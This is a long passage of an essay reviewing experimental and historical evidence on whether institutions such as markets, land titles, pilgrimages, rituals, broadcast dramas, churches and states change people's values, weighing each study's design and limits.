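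People who had traded also became more confident that ordinary people can invest successfully, and their support for letting people invest their national insurance savings in shares rose by about 7.5 points. Their support for spending on unemployment assistance did not change. Participants may have learned that investing is easier than it looks, and so favored allowing it for pensions, without caring any less about the unemployed. The index makes it hard to tell whether their values changed, because it includes both the role of luck in success, which is partly a factual matter, and the acceptability of inequality, which is a matter of values.

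The two experiments also moved people in opposite political directions. The Israelis moved left, on an issue where the left promised economic stability, and the English moved right, on issues where the right favoured markets. The Israelis' views on redistribution, if anything, moved slightly to the right too. Trading seems to make people think more about the economy, and the country's politics then determines which way their views move.

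Trading may also affect how people regard strangers. Jha, Shayo and Weiss found in *Financial market exposure increases generalized trust* that Israelis who held or traded stocks were about 6 percentage points more likely than the control group to say that most people can be trusted, an increase of a quarter. The change seems to have come mainly from political partisans on both sides. Shareholders entrust their money to people they will never meet, and find that these people often serve their interests. But trust is an expectation about how other people will behave, and people can come to trust strangers more without becoming more reliable themselves.

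### Land titles in Buenos Aires

The share experiments lasted weeks, but a legal accident in Argentina let economists study an institution that people had lived with for years. *Property Rights for the Poor* (Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2010) describes how squatters occupied land in a poor suburb of Buenos Aires in 1981. A 1984 law expropriated the land so that the state could give it to the squatters. Some owners accepted the compensation, and the squatters on their plots received legal titles. Other owners went to court, which left the squatters on their land without titles for many years. The families could not have known in 1981 which plots would end up in court, so those with and without titles should have been much alike at the start.

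In *The Formation of Beliefs*, Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky compared the answers of a few hundred of these families in the early 2000s. Squatters with land titles were more likely than their neighbours without them to believe that money is important for happiness and that people can succeed without the support of a large group. They scored about 20 per cent higher on an index of such pro-market beliefs. Their answers resembled those of the general population of Buenos Aires, although the two groups led very different lives.

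The belief about success is odd, because these families got their titles through an organised occupation and an act of parliament. They can't have derived it from an accurate account of how they got their land. Perhaps owning a house that nobody can take away makes people feel that they depend less on their neighbours, and they may well be right. The answer about money and happiness is closer to a value, and it is unlikely to be a passing mood, since most of the families with titles had held them for over a decade. But Di Tella and colleagues had no survey of the squatters' beliefs from before the titles were granted, and assumed that chance had made the two groups alike.

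A more recent experiment in Kananga, with 3,000 property owners, tested a programme that made land titles cheaper and easier to get (Balan 2023, *Formalisation, social institutions, and development*). Only 16 per cent of properties in the city had titles, and the programme raised the share of owners who acquired one by 13.7 percentage points. Balán, Bergeron and colleagues (2026), in *Property rights and social institutions in urban Africa*, report that such a programme also led people to take less part in social institutions and to think less of their chiefs. They suggest that people drop burdensome social obligations once the state offers an alternative. If they are right, many owners had kept up those obligations for protection and otherwise placed little value on them.

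### Laboratory markets and morals

Armin Falk and Nora Szech (2013) made the best-known claim that markets erode morals. They told students in Bonn that each was responsible for the life of a healthy young mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have died, so the experiment saved some of them. When students decided alone, 46 per cent chose to let their mouse die for 10 euros. Others acted as sellers and bargained with a buyer over how to split 20 euros, and the mouse died if they agreed. In markets with one buyer and one seller, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to accept 10 euros or less, compared with 76 per cent in markets with several buyers and sellers.

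A seller in such a market shares the blame with a buyer, sees other people making deals and may think that somebody else's mouse will die anyway. These are all features of the situation. Falk and Szech did not examine whether the sellers cared less about animals afterwards, so by Bowles's test the experiment shows that markets can change behavior without showing that they change values.

The experiment also confounded markets with repetition, because traders had ten rounds to make a deal, whereas the students who decided alone did so once. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir (2023) repeated the comparison and again found less moral behaviour in markets. But when people made the decision alone several times, their behaviour deteriorated in the same way, so repetition rather than trade seems to have been responsible.

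A single experimental design may not reliably show whether competition affects moral behaviour. Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues (2023) asked research teams around the world to design an online experiment on the question. They picked 45 of the designs at random and assigned 18,123 participants to them. On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. With an effect that small, a randomly chosen non-competitor would behave better than a randomly chosen competitor only about 53 times in 100.

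The results of the 45 designs also differed by much more than chance would explain. A team that ran only one of them could have found clear harm, clear benefit or nothing. The mouse experiment is therefore weak evidence that a lifetime of trade coarsens people. The 45 experiments do not refute that idea either, because they were short and competition is only one part of a market.

Markets might well have opposing effects. *Market Cognition* argues that traders have a reason to treat people well, because others can choose whom to trade with, and that this can extend trust beyond the group. But markets also encourage people to see one another as self-interested, so that a kind act looks like a sales technique. A laboratory experiment can easily produce either effect, depending on whether the traders have reputations to protect.

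### A lottery for the Hajj

Every year more Pakistanis apply for the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca, than the government's scheme has places for, so officials hold a lottery. David Clingingsmith, Asim Khwaja and Michael Kremer (2009) surveyed 1,605 applicants about six months after the 2006 pilgrimage. Some applicants who lost the lottery had gone anyway with private operators, and the researchers allowed for this in their estimates.

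The pilgrims prayed more than the others and were more likely to fast outside Ramadan, the month in which Islam requires it. They relied less on local practices such as amulets. They were 22 per cent more likely to say that people of different religions are equal, and they were more in favour of girls' education and women's work. They also thought better of other Muslim sects and ethnic groups, and were no more hostile to non-Muslims.

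The extra fasting is some of the best evidence in these experiments that a rite can strengthen a value. The pilgrims fasted voluntarily, at home, months after the excitement of Mecca. Clingingsmith and colleagues also found little sign that the pilgrims' social role had changed, which makes it less likely that they fasted because neighbours expected more piety from someone who had made the Hajj. However, the Hajj did not create their devotion, since all the applicants were already devout enough to apply for an expensive and tiring journey.

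The new tolerance is different, because it is not obviously something the applicants wanted from the journey. Clingingsmith and colleagues attribute it mainly to meeting Muslims from around the world, and found larger changes among people who had travelled in smaller parties and therefore probably mixed more. The lottery can't separate the effect of the rites from the effect of meeting other pilgrims. Meeting foreign Muslims at a trade fair in Jakarta might have made some of these pilgrims more tolerant too, although praying beside strangers as equals may change people in ways that trading with them does not.

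### Pain and moving in time

At the Thaipusam festival in Mauritius, Hindu men pierce their skin with needles and hooks and drag heavy carts to a temple. Dimitris Xygalatas and colleagues (2013) gave 86 men 200 rupees each after either the procession or an ordinary evening of prayer, and let them donate part of the money anonymously to the temple. Men donated about 80 rupees on average after the prayer. After the procession, the men who had been pierced donated about 130, and those who had walked beside them donated about 160.

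The men were not randomly assigned to an event or to wearing the hooks, so the more generous men may simply have preferred the procession. The observers also gave at least as much as the performers, so feeling pain oneself cannot be necessary for such generosity. McKay and Whitehouse (2014), in *Religion and Morality*, object that researchers often equate "prosocial" behaviour with niceness or morality, when conduct that helps one's own group can harm others. A gift to the temple shows commitment to its community, but not how its members would treat anyone else.

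The usual theory of painful rites has little to do with values. As McNamara (2024) explains in *Cultural Evolution of Religion, Spirituality and Ritual*, a demanding rite shows onlookers something about the performer that is hard to fake, such as commitment to the group. The whole benefit may be that onlookers learn whom to rely on. Laboratory work by Brock Bastian and colleagues (2014) suggests that shared pain can also increase cooperation. Students who had plunged their hands into ice water together cooperated better in a game afterwards than students who had done a painless version. But the game came minutes later, when the students might still have been feeling the effects of the ordeal.

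Many gentler rites involve singing, marching or dancing in time, the part of Durkheim's theory of collective excitement that experimenters can most easily reproduce. They ask people to tap, walk or rock chairs together or out of step, then measure how much the participants like one another or how well they cooperate. Mogan, Fischer and Bulbulia (2017) combined 42 such studies, with 4,327 participants, and found that moving in synchrony increased cooperation and feelings of closeness and improved mood.

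Atwood, Schachner and Mehr (2022) doubt that moving together itself caused the reported effects. Most of the published studies they reviewed had no adequate safeguard against experimenters influencing the results, for example by being warmer to the groups that moved together. Several attempts to repeat the findings with better safeguards had failed. Atwood and colleagues also described the procedure to people who had not taken part and asked how it would make them feel. These people's guesses closely matched the published results, including which measures would show no effect. Participants in the original studies may therefore have reported what they thought moving together ought to do.

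Expectation may also be part of how real rites work. People who believe a ceremony will unite them could come away more united because of that belief, an effect Durkheim credited to the gathering itself. Either way, almost all of these studies measured people immediately afterwards, so they don't show whether rites change the lasting standards people live by.

### Television serials in Brazil

Stories let people see ways of living that their own village may not offer. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Globo television network spread across Brazil area by area, bringing evening serials called novelas to huge audiences. Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea (2012) examined 115 novelas and found that 72 per cent of the leading female characters under 50 had no children and 21 per cent had only one, while real Brazilian women at the time had far more.

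After an area began to receive Globo, the chance that a woman there would give birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or 5 per cent of the average. The effect was largest among poorer women and those close in age to the main characters. Parents in areas that received the signal were also more likely to name their children after characters, which shows they had paid attention. Globo did not expand at random, and may have gone first to places that were already changing. But births did not fall before the signal arrived, which makes that explanation less likely.

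We cannot tell from the data what viewers learned from the novelas. Some women may have come to see a small family as a better life. Others may have already wanted fewer children and learned from the novelas that other people would accept this, or that their husbands might. Both groups would change their behavior in the same way, but only the first group's values would have changed.

### Drama that changes what people think others approve of

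Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) separated the two possibilities by asking about each in an experiment in Rwanda, about ten years after the 1994 genocide. *Musekeweya*, or "New Dawn", is a radio serial about two villages in conflict, with characters who speak out against violence and fall in love with people from the other village. Every month for a year, research assistants played it to groups of about 40 adults in randomly chosen communities. Other communities heard a serial about health. The sites included prisons and villages of genocide survivors.

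At the end of the year, the two audiences held similar personal beliefs about the causes of prejudice and violence, and about whether marriage between groups brings peace. They differed in what they thought people in their community did and should do. Those who had heard *Musekeweya* were more likely to say, for example, that people should not advise their children against marrying into another group, and that people should speak up when they disagree. The audiences also behaved differently when the researchers gave each group a stereo and a set of tapes to share. The health audiences tended to leave them with a local leader, while the *Musekeweya* audiences argued about what to do and more often chose to manage them together.

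Paluck concluded that the serial had changed perceptions of social norms more than private convictions. Some of her questions about norms were about what people *should* do, so they did not fully separate the two. Still, the finding is some evidence against the idea that stories work by changing private feelings. It suggests that a drama can change how a whole village behaves without changing many people's minds.

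An experiment by Eric Arias (2019) in a village in Oaxaca, Mexico, supports this. He tested a radio serial that opposed violence towards women. It had no detectable effect on people who listened alone, but those who heard it in public, and so knew that their neighbours were hearing it too, became more likely to reject such violence and to support equal roles for women. They also became more pessimistic about whether the violence would decline, perhaps because they now knew how common it was.

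Donald Green, Anna Wilke and Jasper Cooper (2020) showed short dramas about domestic violence during film festivals in villages chosen at random from 112 in Uganda. Eight months later, women in those villages were more willing to report violence to the authorities, and fewer households appeared to have experienced it, but people's views on whether such violence is ever acceptable had hardly changed. The dramas seem to have persuaded women that speaking out would bring help rather than gossip.

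### New values, stronger values or new beliefs

The studies measured people after very different intervals, which affects how much each can say about a *lasting* standard.

| Exposure | Last measured | Most likely change |
|---|---|---|
| Religious course, Philippines | 30 months after it ended | Existing faith grew stronger, then faded; some people changed church |
| Rides to market, Congo | 9 months after they ended | Priorities, and beliefs about how to succeed |
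| Shares, Israel and England | About a year later | Mostly beliefs about the economy; perhaps views of fairness |
| Land titles, Argentina | Over a decade after most titles | Beliefs about success; perhaps the importance of money |
| Hajj, Pakistan | About 6 months after the journey | Existing devotion grew stronger; tolerance of other groups widened |
| *Musekeweya*, Rwanda | At the end of the year | Beliefs about what others do and approve of |

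None of these institutions has been shown to give people a value they had no earlier leaning toward. This gives some support to the expression view, as does the fact that the course in the Philippines mainly affected the faith of people who were already Christian. But the Congo and Hajj results are hard to fit into a strict expression view, which predicts that new institutions change conduct but barely change values. Both exposures changed how people ranked things or whom they regarded as equals, and the changes were still present months afterward.

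The experiments are a rather lenient test of the expression view. Nearly all the participants were adults in societies that already had the institution being studied, so they had had years to absorb its values. A Filipino who has known about Jesus since infancy cannot acquire Christian values from scratch in 15 weeks. To see an institution create a value, researchers would probably have to follow people who grew up with it and compare them with people who did not, and no ethics committee would let them assign children to the two groups.

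A change in beliefs may also become a change in values. A Congolese mother who now thinks that saving gets people further than prayer may teach her daughter to save, praise her when she does, and be ashamed of a son who wastes his money. The daughter could grow up admiring thrift for its own sake. If so, a trial that ends after nine months would record only the mother's change of opinion and miss the value her daughter later acquires.

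## Historical records of markets, churches, states and gods

Historical records cover the generations that such a trial leaves out, but they bring back the problem of correlation, because markets and kings were not assigned to peoples at random. Researchers can narrow down the causes in several ways. They can check the order of events, since a value that appeared centuries before an institution cannot have come from it. They can compare neighbouring groups with similar climates and ancestry but different institutions. They can also look for an *instrumental variable*, an outside influence on the institution that affects the value only through the institution.

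Suppose boats can travel up a river as far as a waterfall. Below the falls 80 per cent of villages have a market, and above them 30 per cent do. Someone drops purses in every village, and finders return 55 per cent below the falls and 45 per cent above. If the waterfall affects honesty only through markets, the 10-point gap in honesty must come from the 50-point gap in markets. Having a market then raises the share of purses returned by 10 ÷ 50, or 20 percentage points. The villagers' earlier honesty cannot explain the gap, because it did not determine where the waterfall is. But the calculation fails if the boats also carry missionaries, or if honest people moved downstream to trade.

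### Trade and money in folktales

Peoples without writing left few records of what they valued, but outsiders wrote down many of their stories. The folklorist Yuri Berezkin catalogued 2,564 motifs, each a short summary of a story, image or lesson, and noted which peoples told them. The economists Stelios Michalopoulos and Melanie Xue then searched the summaries for concepts by computer, counting a concept as present if a summary contained the word itself or any of the 50 terms most closely related to it.

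In *Market exposure and human morality* (2023), the economist Enke used these data to compare 943 pre-industrial peoples. He measured each people's exposure to markets by the share of 30 concepts, such as trade, money and profit, that appear in its folklore, and related this to four measures of morality.

| Measure | What Enke counted | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosociality | Concepts such as sharing and helping, minus those such as selfishness | 0.29 | 0.19 to 0.39 |
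| Trust | Share of trust-related concepts that appear | 0.41 | 0.31 to 0.51 |
| Universalism | Concepts such as justice and tolerance, relative to those such as family and obedience | 0.40 | 0.29 to 0.52 |
| Moral emotions | Frequency of guilt, shame and anger | 0.44 | 0.37 to 0.50 |

Among peoples on the same continent with the same number of recorded motifs, one that scores a standard deviation higher on markets tends to score 0.40 standard deviations higher on universalism. These links are clear but modest. Depending on the measure, markets account for between 3 and 14 per cent of the variation that remains after adjusting for continent and number of motifs.

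The links are about as strong among peoples within the same modern country, and they hold between pairs of peoples who live less than 100 kilometres apart. Enke also checked whether markets were only a proxy for modern life in general. Peoples were less universalist when their stories had more mentions of schools and teachers, or of legal and political institutions.

Moral people might have been better at trading, so Enke used two instruments for exposure to markets. Peoples near old trade routes had more exposure regardless of their morals, as did peoples in ecologically varied areas, where neighbours produced different goods and gained more by exchanging them. The exposure predicted by these instruments is still associated with higher scores on all four measures, although the result for trust becomes uncertain when Enke compares only peoples within the same country.

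The estimate for universalism, however, rises from 0.40 to 1.32. One possible reason is that folklore is a noisy measure of markets, and noise makes ordinary estimates too small. Another is that trade routes spread universal values in other ways, such as by carrying missionaries. Enke took the trade-route measure from research on how trade helped Islam to spread, and Islam teaches duties that cross tribal lines. Traders also carry stories, so a tale about an honest merchant could reach a people and raise their scores for both markets and morals before anyone's conduct had changed. Using ecological variety alone gives similar results, but it too may have attracted travellers with new beliefs.

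Enke acknowledges that his word counts, like those of Alfano and colleagues, ignore context. A story about a miser who cheats a trusting neighbour and dies ashamed would count towards money, trust and shame. Enke checked his moral measures by showing that they are higher among peoples who believe in a moralizing god, since such religions are thought to encourage prosocial behaviour. The check is weak because scholars dispute whether they do.

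A newer working paper, Garrison's *The Sociocultural Effects of Markets and Capitalism*, examines capitalism as well as markets. People can buy and sell for centuries without capitalism, in which owners invest for profit and hire workers. Using folklore and ethnographic texts, Garrison found that markets and capitalism lead people to put human interests above the rest of nature, treat nature as less sacred and form more unequal societies. Karl Polanyi would probably have expected land to lose its sacredness once people could sell it. The ethnographic texts also suggest that capitalism has social effects of its own. Unlike Enke, Garrison found little evidence that either institution promotes prosociality or morality. The two analyses disagree on this main point despite using very similar material, so folklore can't settle it.

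Other records suggest that the effect of trade depends on who gains from it. *Moral Boundaries* (Enke 2023), a review of this research, describes two cases. Muslims had advantages in Indian Ocean shipping, so Hindus in medieval trading ports gained by dealing with them. Saumitra Jha found that riots between Hindus and Muslims were rarer in these ports even in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. In Germany, Jews had been almost the only moneylenders because the Catholic Church forbade usury. After the Reformation, Protestants could compete with them, and Sascha Becker and Luigi Pascali found that persecution and anti-Jewish publications became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones. Self-interest may explain both cases, though centuries of peace in the Indian ports suggest that people there had also acquired habits of getting along.

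Enke concludes that no single study of markets and morality across societies firmly establishes causation, but that together the studies suggest markets make moral concern more universal, meaning that people treat strangers and relatives more equally, not that they care more about others overall. A universalist whose total concern is fixed has less for family and friends. If markets do have this effect, they change how widely people apply a value they already hold, as they may have done in Greenland.

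### Gods and the growth of large societies

Norenzayan and his colleagues think belief in watchful gods helped some groups outcompete others. If so, societies should have grown faster once the belief appeared. Whitehouse, François and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, using Seshat, a database that records past societies century by century. They covered 414 societies in 30 regions over 10,000 years, and combined 51 variables, such as population and levels of government, into a score for social complexity.

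In the 12 regions with enough data, complexity grew more than five times as fast before moralizing gods appeared as afterwards. In ten of the 12, the gods appeared within a century of society passing a threshold that corresponds to about a million people. Regular or centrally policed rituals appeared an average of 1,100 years before the gods. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that moralizing gods were not necessary for the rise of large societies, though they might have helped hold those societies together.

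The result depended on how the original team had filled gaps in the data. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determines conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that 490 of the 801 entries on moralizing gods, or 61 per cent, were "unknown", mostly for smaller societies. The original team had counted all of these as showing no such gods. Only one entry recorded a known absence before the gods' first appearance in a region. In the data for Hawaii, moralizing gods first appear when Europeans arrived and wrote about them.

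Whitehouse and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, pointing out that in nine of the 12 regions writing appeared before the gods did, by an average of 400 years. But early scribes may have had little reason to record that a god punished liars, and much of what they wrote has been lost. When Beheim and colleagues moved each first appearance back by one century, the smallest step the data allow, complexity grew almost twice as fast after the gods appeared as before. Using only the known entries, they estimated that the gods had emerged an average of about 960 years before the first record of them. Beheim's colleagues included Norenzayan and Henrich, whose theory was at stake, but the group published its code, so others can check the calculation.

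One of the original team replied, in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods*, that the critics had mishandled cases in which conquest or contact brought the gods from societies that were already complex. The concern is reasonable, because a god's arrival by conquest has a fairly definite date. But Beheim and colleagues also got similar results for the six regions where the gods had not arrived through conquest or mission.

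The team retracted the letter in 2021 and published a corrected and extended version, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2021). They report the same main finding, that the largest increases in complexity came before moralizing gods.

A related paper, *Explaining the Rise of Moralizing Religions* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2021), examined what else might explain why complex societies so often have such religions. It replaced the yes-or-no question about gods with seven features, such as whether supernatural punishment falls on the guilty individual and whether ordinary people believe in it. A religion with all seven scores 1, and each missing feature halves the score. The paper then tested which conditions in one century predicted religion and complexity in the next, allowing for the influence of neighbours and of peoples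 with related languages.

Cavalry, military technology and productive farming predicted higher scores for both moralizing religion and social complexity. Once Turchin and colleagues had taken these factors into account, neither religion nor complexity predicted the other. The main rise in moralizing religion came, on average, about 300 years after a society passed the level of complexity typical of a population of 200,000. The researchers conclude that war between societies, supported by farming, drove both developments.

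The overall result held when the researchers dropped uncertain entries instead of inferring that gods were absent, and when they used the earliest sign of any of the seven features, which typically came several centuries sooner. This makes the later analysis much more credible than the letter. But the researchers acknowledge that cavalry may be a proxy for some other process, and horses spread across Eurasia together with iron weapons, trade and new ideas.

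Purzycki and colleagues still objected to the way the team had inferred absences, and they used a simulation to argue that the team's method could not identify causes. Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) answered in *Big Gods and big science* that the simulation made unrealistic assumptions, and that hundreds of pages of notes and tables justified the inferences. Historians can use the notes to argue about each case, but the notes can't supply evidence about what people believed before anyone wrote it down.

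If war and farming led to both large societies and belief in strict gods, the tendency of the two to occur together is no longer evidence that religion made large societies possible. Belief in these gods could still have changed people's values, for example by making them more honest, even if it did not help societies grow. Seshat can't show whether it did, because it records what religions taught and who accepted it, but not how believers treated strangers when no one was watching.

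### The medieval Church and the family

A religious institution may also change values without preaching them. Jonathan Schulz, Duman Bahrami-Rad, Jonathan Beauchamp and Joseph Henrich (2019) argue that the Western Church, which became the Roman Catholic Church, changed values by breaking up extended families. From about the sixth century, bishops forbade people to marry their cousins, and by the eleventh century the ban extended to sixth cousins. The Church also opposed polygamy and marriage to a brother's widow.

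Such rules made it harder for clans to use marriage to hold on to land and loyalty. Schulz and colleagues argue that people came to live in small households and to rely on non-relatives in towns, guilds and monasteries. Over many generations, in their account, people became more individualistic, less conformist and more willing to trust strangers, which could happen without any bishop intending it.

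Schulz and colleagues tested the idea with 24 psychological measures, drawn from surveys, experiments and the unpaid parking tickets of United Nations diplomats in New York. Populations that had spent longer under the Western Church tended to have looser kinship and the expected psychological traits, and the pattern also appeared among regions within Europe. The researchers then compared children of immigrants who had grown up in the same European country. Those whose families came from places with tighter kinship tended to be more conformist and less trusting of strangers. Since they all lived under the same laws, the difference probably came from their families and communities.

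Enke's review describes similar results from other data. People in societies with a history of tight kinship put more weight on loyalty, revenge and shame, while people in societies with loose kinship put more on universal rules and guilt. Augustin Bergeron found more universalist values among people living near former Christian missions in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. This finding is useful because it comes from outside Europe, but missionaries chose where to settle and often ran schools.

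The history is more doubtful than the psychology. The argument that the Church broke up clans assumes that clans were important in western Europe, which some historians doubt. Richard Saller and Brent Shaw found in 1984 that people in the western Roman Empire mostly put up tombstones to their husbands, wives, parents and children. Alexander Murray argued in 1983 that the early Germanic peoples were not organised in clans either.

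Ancient DNA also raises doubts about how much the Church's ban on cousin marriage changed. Harald Ringbauer and colleagues (2021) examined 1,785 people from the past 45,000 years, most of them from Eurasia, and found that only 54, or 3 per cent, had the long stretches of matching DNA typical of children of first cousins or closer relatives. If Europeans seldom married first cousins anyway, banning such marriages would have changed little, although a ban on marrying sixth cousins might still have mattered. Guido Gnecchi-Ruscone and colleagues (2024) reconstructed families from sixth- to ninth-century Avar cemeteries in Hungary. The Avars had large families organised through the male line, yet they avoided marrying relatives. Strong clans can evidently survive without cousin marriage, so if the Church weakened clans, its other rules would have to account for much of the effect.

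Comparisons of countries also suffer from Galton's problem. Scott Claessens and colleagues (2023) re-examined 12 published correlations between countries and found that half were no longer distinguishable from zero after controlling for geography and shared cultural ancestry. Comparing regions within Europe reduces this problem but does not remove it, because the regions that the Western Church reached early also tended to have Roman towns, roads and laws.

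Otto complained in *The cultural foundations of cooperation enforcement* (2026) that researchers often leave unclear how tight kinship, moral beliefs and ways of punishing cheats reinforce one another. This matters for the claim about the Church because people who already lived in small households would have found its marriage rules easier to accept. The comparison of immigrants' children makes it fairly likely that families pass on different attitudes to strangers, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that medieval bishops caused the difference.

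### A state that may have weakened a value

Sara Lowes, Nathan Nunn, James Robinson and Jonathan Weigel (2017) found that descendants of the Kuba Kingdom value rules less than descendants of its neighbours, although one might expect people to learn to value rules from a government that enforces them. King Shyaam founded the kingdom in the early seventeenth century in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. It had an unwritten constitution, courts with juries, police and taxes, while its neighbours lived in independent villages and small chiefdoms.

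Lowes and colleagues compared people from the Kuba Kingdom with people from just outside it. Many in both groups trace their descent to the same legendary ancestor, Woot, so their cultures were probably similar before Shyaam's time. The participants lived in the city of Kananga, beyond the reach of the old kingdom's courts. In the game with two cups and a die, where players can cheat unseen, those from the kingdom broke the rules more.

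Lowes and colleagues favour an explanation based on parenting. Teaching a child to follow rules takes effort, and parents have less reason to make it if courts and police will enforce the rules anyway. In the honesty model, parents who can count on the fine do less to instil guilt. Kuba parents did say that it was less important to teach children values related to following rules. The result is the reverse of Bowles's test, because people carried a *weaker* value into a setting where the institution no longer monitored them.

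Enforcement need not have this effect. Enke's review describes a model by Guido Tabellini in which parents prepare children for the people they will meet. If courts enforce only local bargains, a child who cooperates with distant strangers will be cheated, so parents teach loyalty to those nearby. If courts also protect bargains between strangers, children benefit from cooperating with strangers, and parents have more reason to teach them to do so. A state could therefore make parents less eager to teach obedience to rules and more willing to teach fairness to outsiders.

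The Kuba result has other possible explanations. Heavy taxes might have taught people to evade rules, or the people who moved to Kananga might differ from those who stayed behind. The Kuba kingdom is also only one case, and research on Rwanda points the other way. Leander Heldring (2021) found that villages which had come under the Rwandan kingdom a century earlier than others saw about twice as much violence in the state-organised genocide of 1994, but were less violent when the government promoted peace. Heldring attributes both patterns to a lasting habit of obeying the state. Rwanda's later rulers went on demanding obedience, which may have given parents a reason to keep teaching it.

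## What happens when institutions are banned, lost or built afresh

The Kuba and their neighbours, like every people in the historical record, inherited most of their institutions from earlier societies. In 1971 Robin Fox imagined a people who had inherited none, living on a remote island for many generations. He expected that within a few generations of developing a language they would have marriage, property, taboos, dancing, myths, initiation rites, beliefs about the supernatural and ways of settling disputes.

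A defender of the expression view would expect much the same. On the two-way view, the islanders would develop some form of marriage, but nobody could predict whether a man would have one wife or three, or whether people would admire chastity. On the origin view, the islanders would start with appetites and attachments, and what they came to value would depend on which institutions they happened to build, so two such islands might have very little in common.

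Even a perfect run of the experiment would leave open what the islanders valued, because Fox mostly listed practices, not values. Islanders who married might consider marriage sacred or a convenient living arrangement.

Singh suggests that the Andaman Islanders, in the Bay of Bengal, may be the closest real case. Their population probably once shrank enough to destroy much of their culture, and the genetic evidence is consistent with long isolation afterwards. Yet by the time Radcliffe-Brown described them in 1922, they had marriage, shamans, dance music, origin myths and rites of passage. Singh calls the example speculative, and its weak point is that nobody knows whether the islanders ever lost these things or simply kept them.

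### A market in a prison camp

*The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* (Radford, 1945) describes a better-documented market. Radford was a British prisoner of war, held in Italy and then Germany, in camps of 1,200 to 2,500 people. Prisoners received roughly equal rations and Red Cross parcels, produced almost nothing, and did not have to work for food.

Soon after their capture, the prisoners stopped giving away spare food and cigarettes and began to trade them, because their tastes differed. Within about a month they were quoting all prices in cigarettes, which even non-smokers accepted as payment. Later the camp had notice boards for offers, a shop, laundrymen who charged two cigarettes a garment, and a coffee-stall owner who hired labour and for a time employed an accountant. Some prisoners lived as middlemen. One bought food when rations were handed out and sold it shortly before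 the next handout, when prices were higher.

Radford thought that this market arose "not by conscious imitation" but in response to immediate needs. The men may still have imitated markets without being conscious of it, since they had used money all their lives and called their notice board the Exchange and Mart, the name of a British magazine of small advertisements. The camp shows how quickly people who know about markets can rebuild one without orders, but it can't show that people who had never seen a market would invent one.

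The camp's trade does offer some evidence about values. The prisoners felt strongly that everything had a "just price", which was roughly what it fetched when cigarettes were plentiful. Everyone knew this price, though no one could explain it, and it differed between camps. When cigarettes ran short and prices fell, prisoners resented those who still had reserves and bought cheaply. They also disliked middlemen, except those who took an obvious risk, such as paying in advance for a sugar ration. The camp's authorities tried to hold prices near a recommended scale, with wide support at first. But supplies of parcels and cigarettes fell by half in August 1944, sellers turned to the black market, and the authorities eventually gave up.

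No prisoner can have arrived with a belief about how many cigarettes a shirt ought to cost, so prisoners must have formed that part of the standard in the camp. The idea that a price can be unjust probably predated the camp, since it is common elsewhere too. Almost everyone traded and found it useful, yet many kept condemning the market's effect on prices. Using a market for a few years is evidently not enough to make people think its results are fair.

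Trade also left some older rules intact. Sikh prisoners, who presumably avoided beef for religious reasons, at first traded their tinned beef for almost any other food. They soon learned to insist on jam and margarine in return, but they still kept the rule.

Inmates of American prisons once kept to loose, overlapping cliques, according to a history by David Skarbek. In 1957 young Mexican Americans in a Californian prison formed a gang to defend themselves. Membership was exclusive and for life, and other inmates soon formed gangs to compete with it. The founders wanted safety, and they created an institution that required strict loyalty. It is hard to know whether members came to care about loyalty for its own sake, because a gang could punish anyone who left.

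### Banned religions

After a ban, people can revive an institution from memory without having to invent it again. Rulers and religious authorities have often tried to get rid of shamans, but have usually failed or succeeded only temporarily. Soviet officials persecuted shamans across Siberia, but in the 1990s shamans in Tuva were seeing clients openly again. Albania's government closed the country's churches and mosques in 1967 and outlawed religion. It lifted the ban in 1990, and in the 2011 census most people still named a religion.

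These revivals fit the view that institutions express more basic human drives, but memory and outside help partly explain them. Some people had practised in secret, grandparents could teach what they knew, and foreign missionaries came to Albania after the ban ended. An Albanian who tells a census-taker that she is Muslim may also be describing her family rather than her beliefs.

Religion recovered much less in East Germany, where the communist government discouraged it without outlawing it. In an international survey in 2008, about half the people in the former East Germany said they did not believe in God, compared with about a tenth in the former West Germany. The west had far more Catholics before the division, but that can hardly explain so large a gap. A state can apparently weaken a faith so much that it does not return within a generation.

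The East German government promoted the *Jugendweihe*, a secular coming-of-age ceremony, as a rival to Protestant confirmation. Many families kept holding it after the state ended in 1990. They seem to have wanted a ceremony to mark the end of childhood, whether or not it was religious. This is roughly what the two-way view predicts when people lose an institution.

### The kibbutz children's houses

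Members of the kibbutzim, collective communities that Zionist settlers founded in Palestine from the early twentieth century, tried to replace the family as the place where children grow up. Shor and Simchai (2009) describe the system in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*. From birth, children lived in a house with others of about the same age, under a trained caregiver. They spent two to four hours with their parents each afternoon, then went back to the children's house to sleep. From the late 1970s most kibbutzim gradually gave this up, and by the early 1990s none still did it.

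Many of the parents who brought their children home had grown up in children's houses. If living under an institution were enough to make people value it, these parents should have been the most likely to defend it. Their choice suggests that the wish to keep one's children close is a drive that communal upbringing did not remove.

But the system lasted more than half a century, so the drive did not overwhelm it quickly. Kibbutz members could also see how other Israelis lived, and they were losing faith in collective ownership at about the same time. An isolated community that still believed in collective ownership might have kept its children's houses longer.

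### The songs the Northern Aché lost

Fox's prediction looks weakest where people have lost a practice and not recovered it. ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025) reports on a study of the Northern Aché of Paraguay by Singh and the anthropologist Kim Hill. Hill lived with them for more than 120 months between 1977 and 2020, and never saw them dance or heard anyone sing to a baby. They did sing, but alone, the men mostly about hunting and the women mostly about loved ones who had died.

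The Northern Aché's ancestors probably had both practices. The Southern Aché dance together and play flutes. Genetic evidence also suggests the Northern Aché may be related to earlier farming communities whose other descendants still dance, according to Nautilus' *This Plaintive Song Is from a Land Without Lullabies*.

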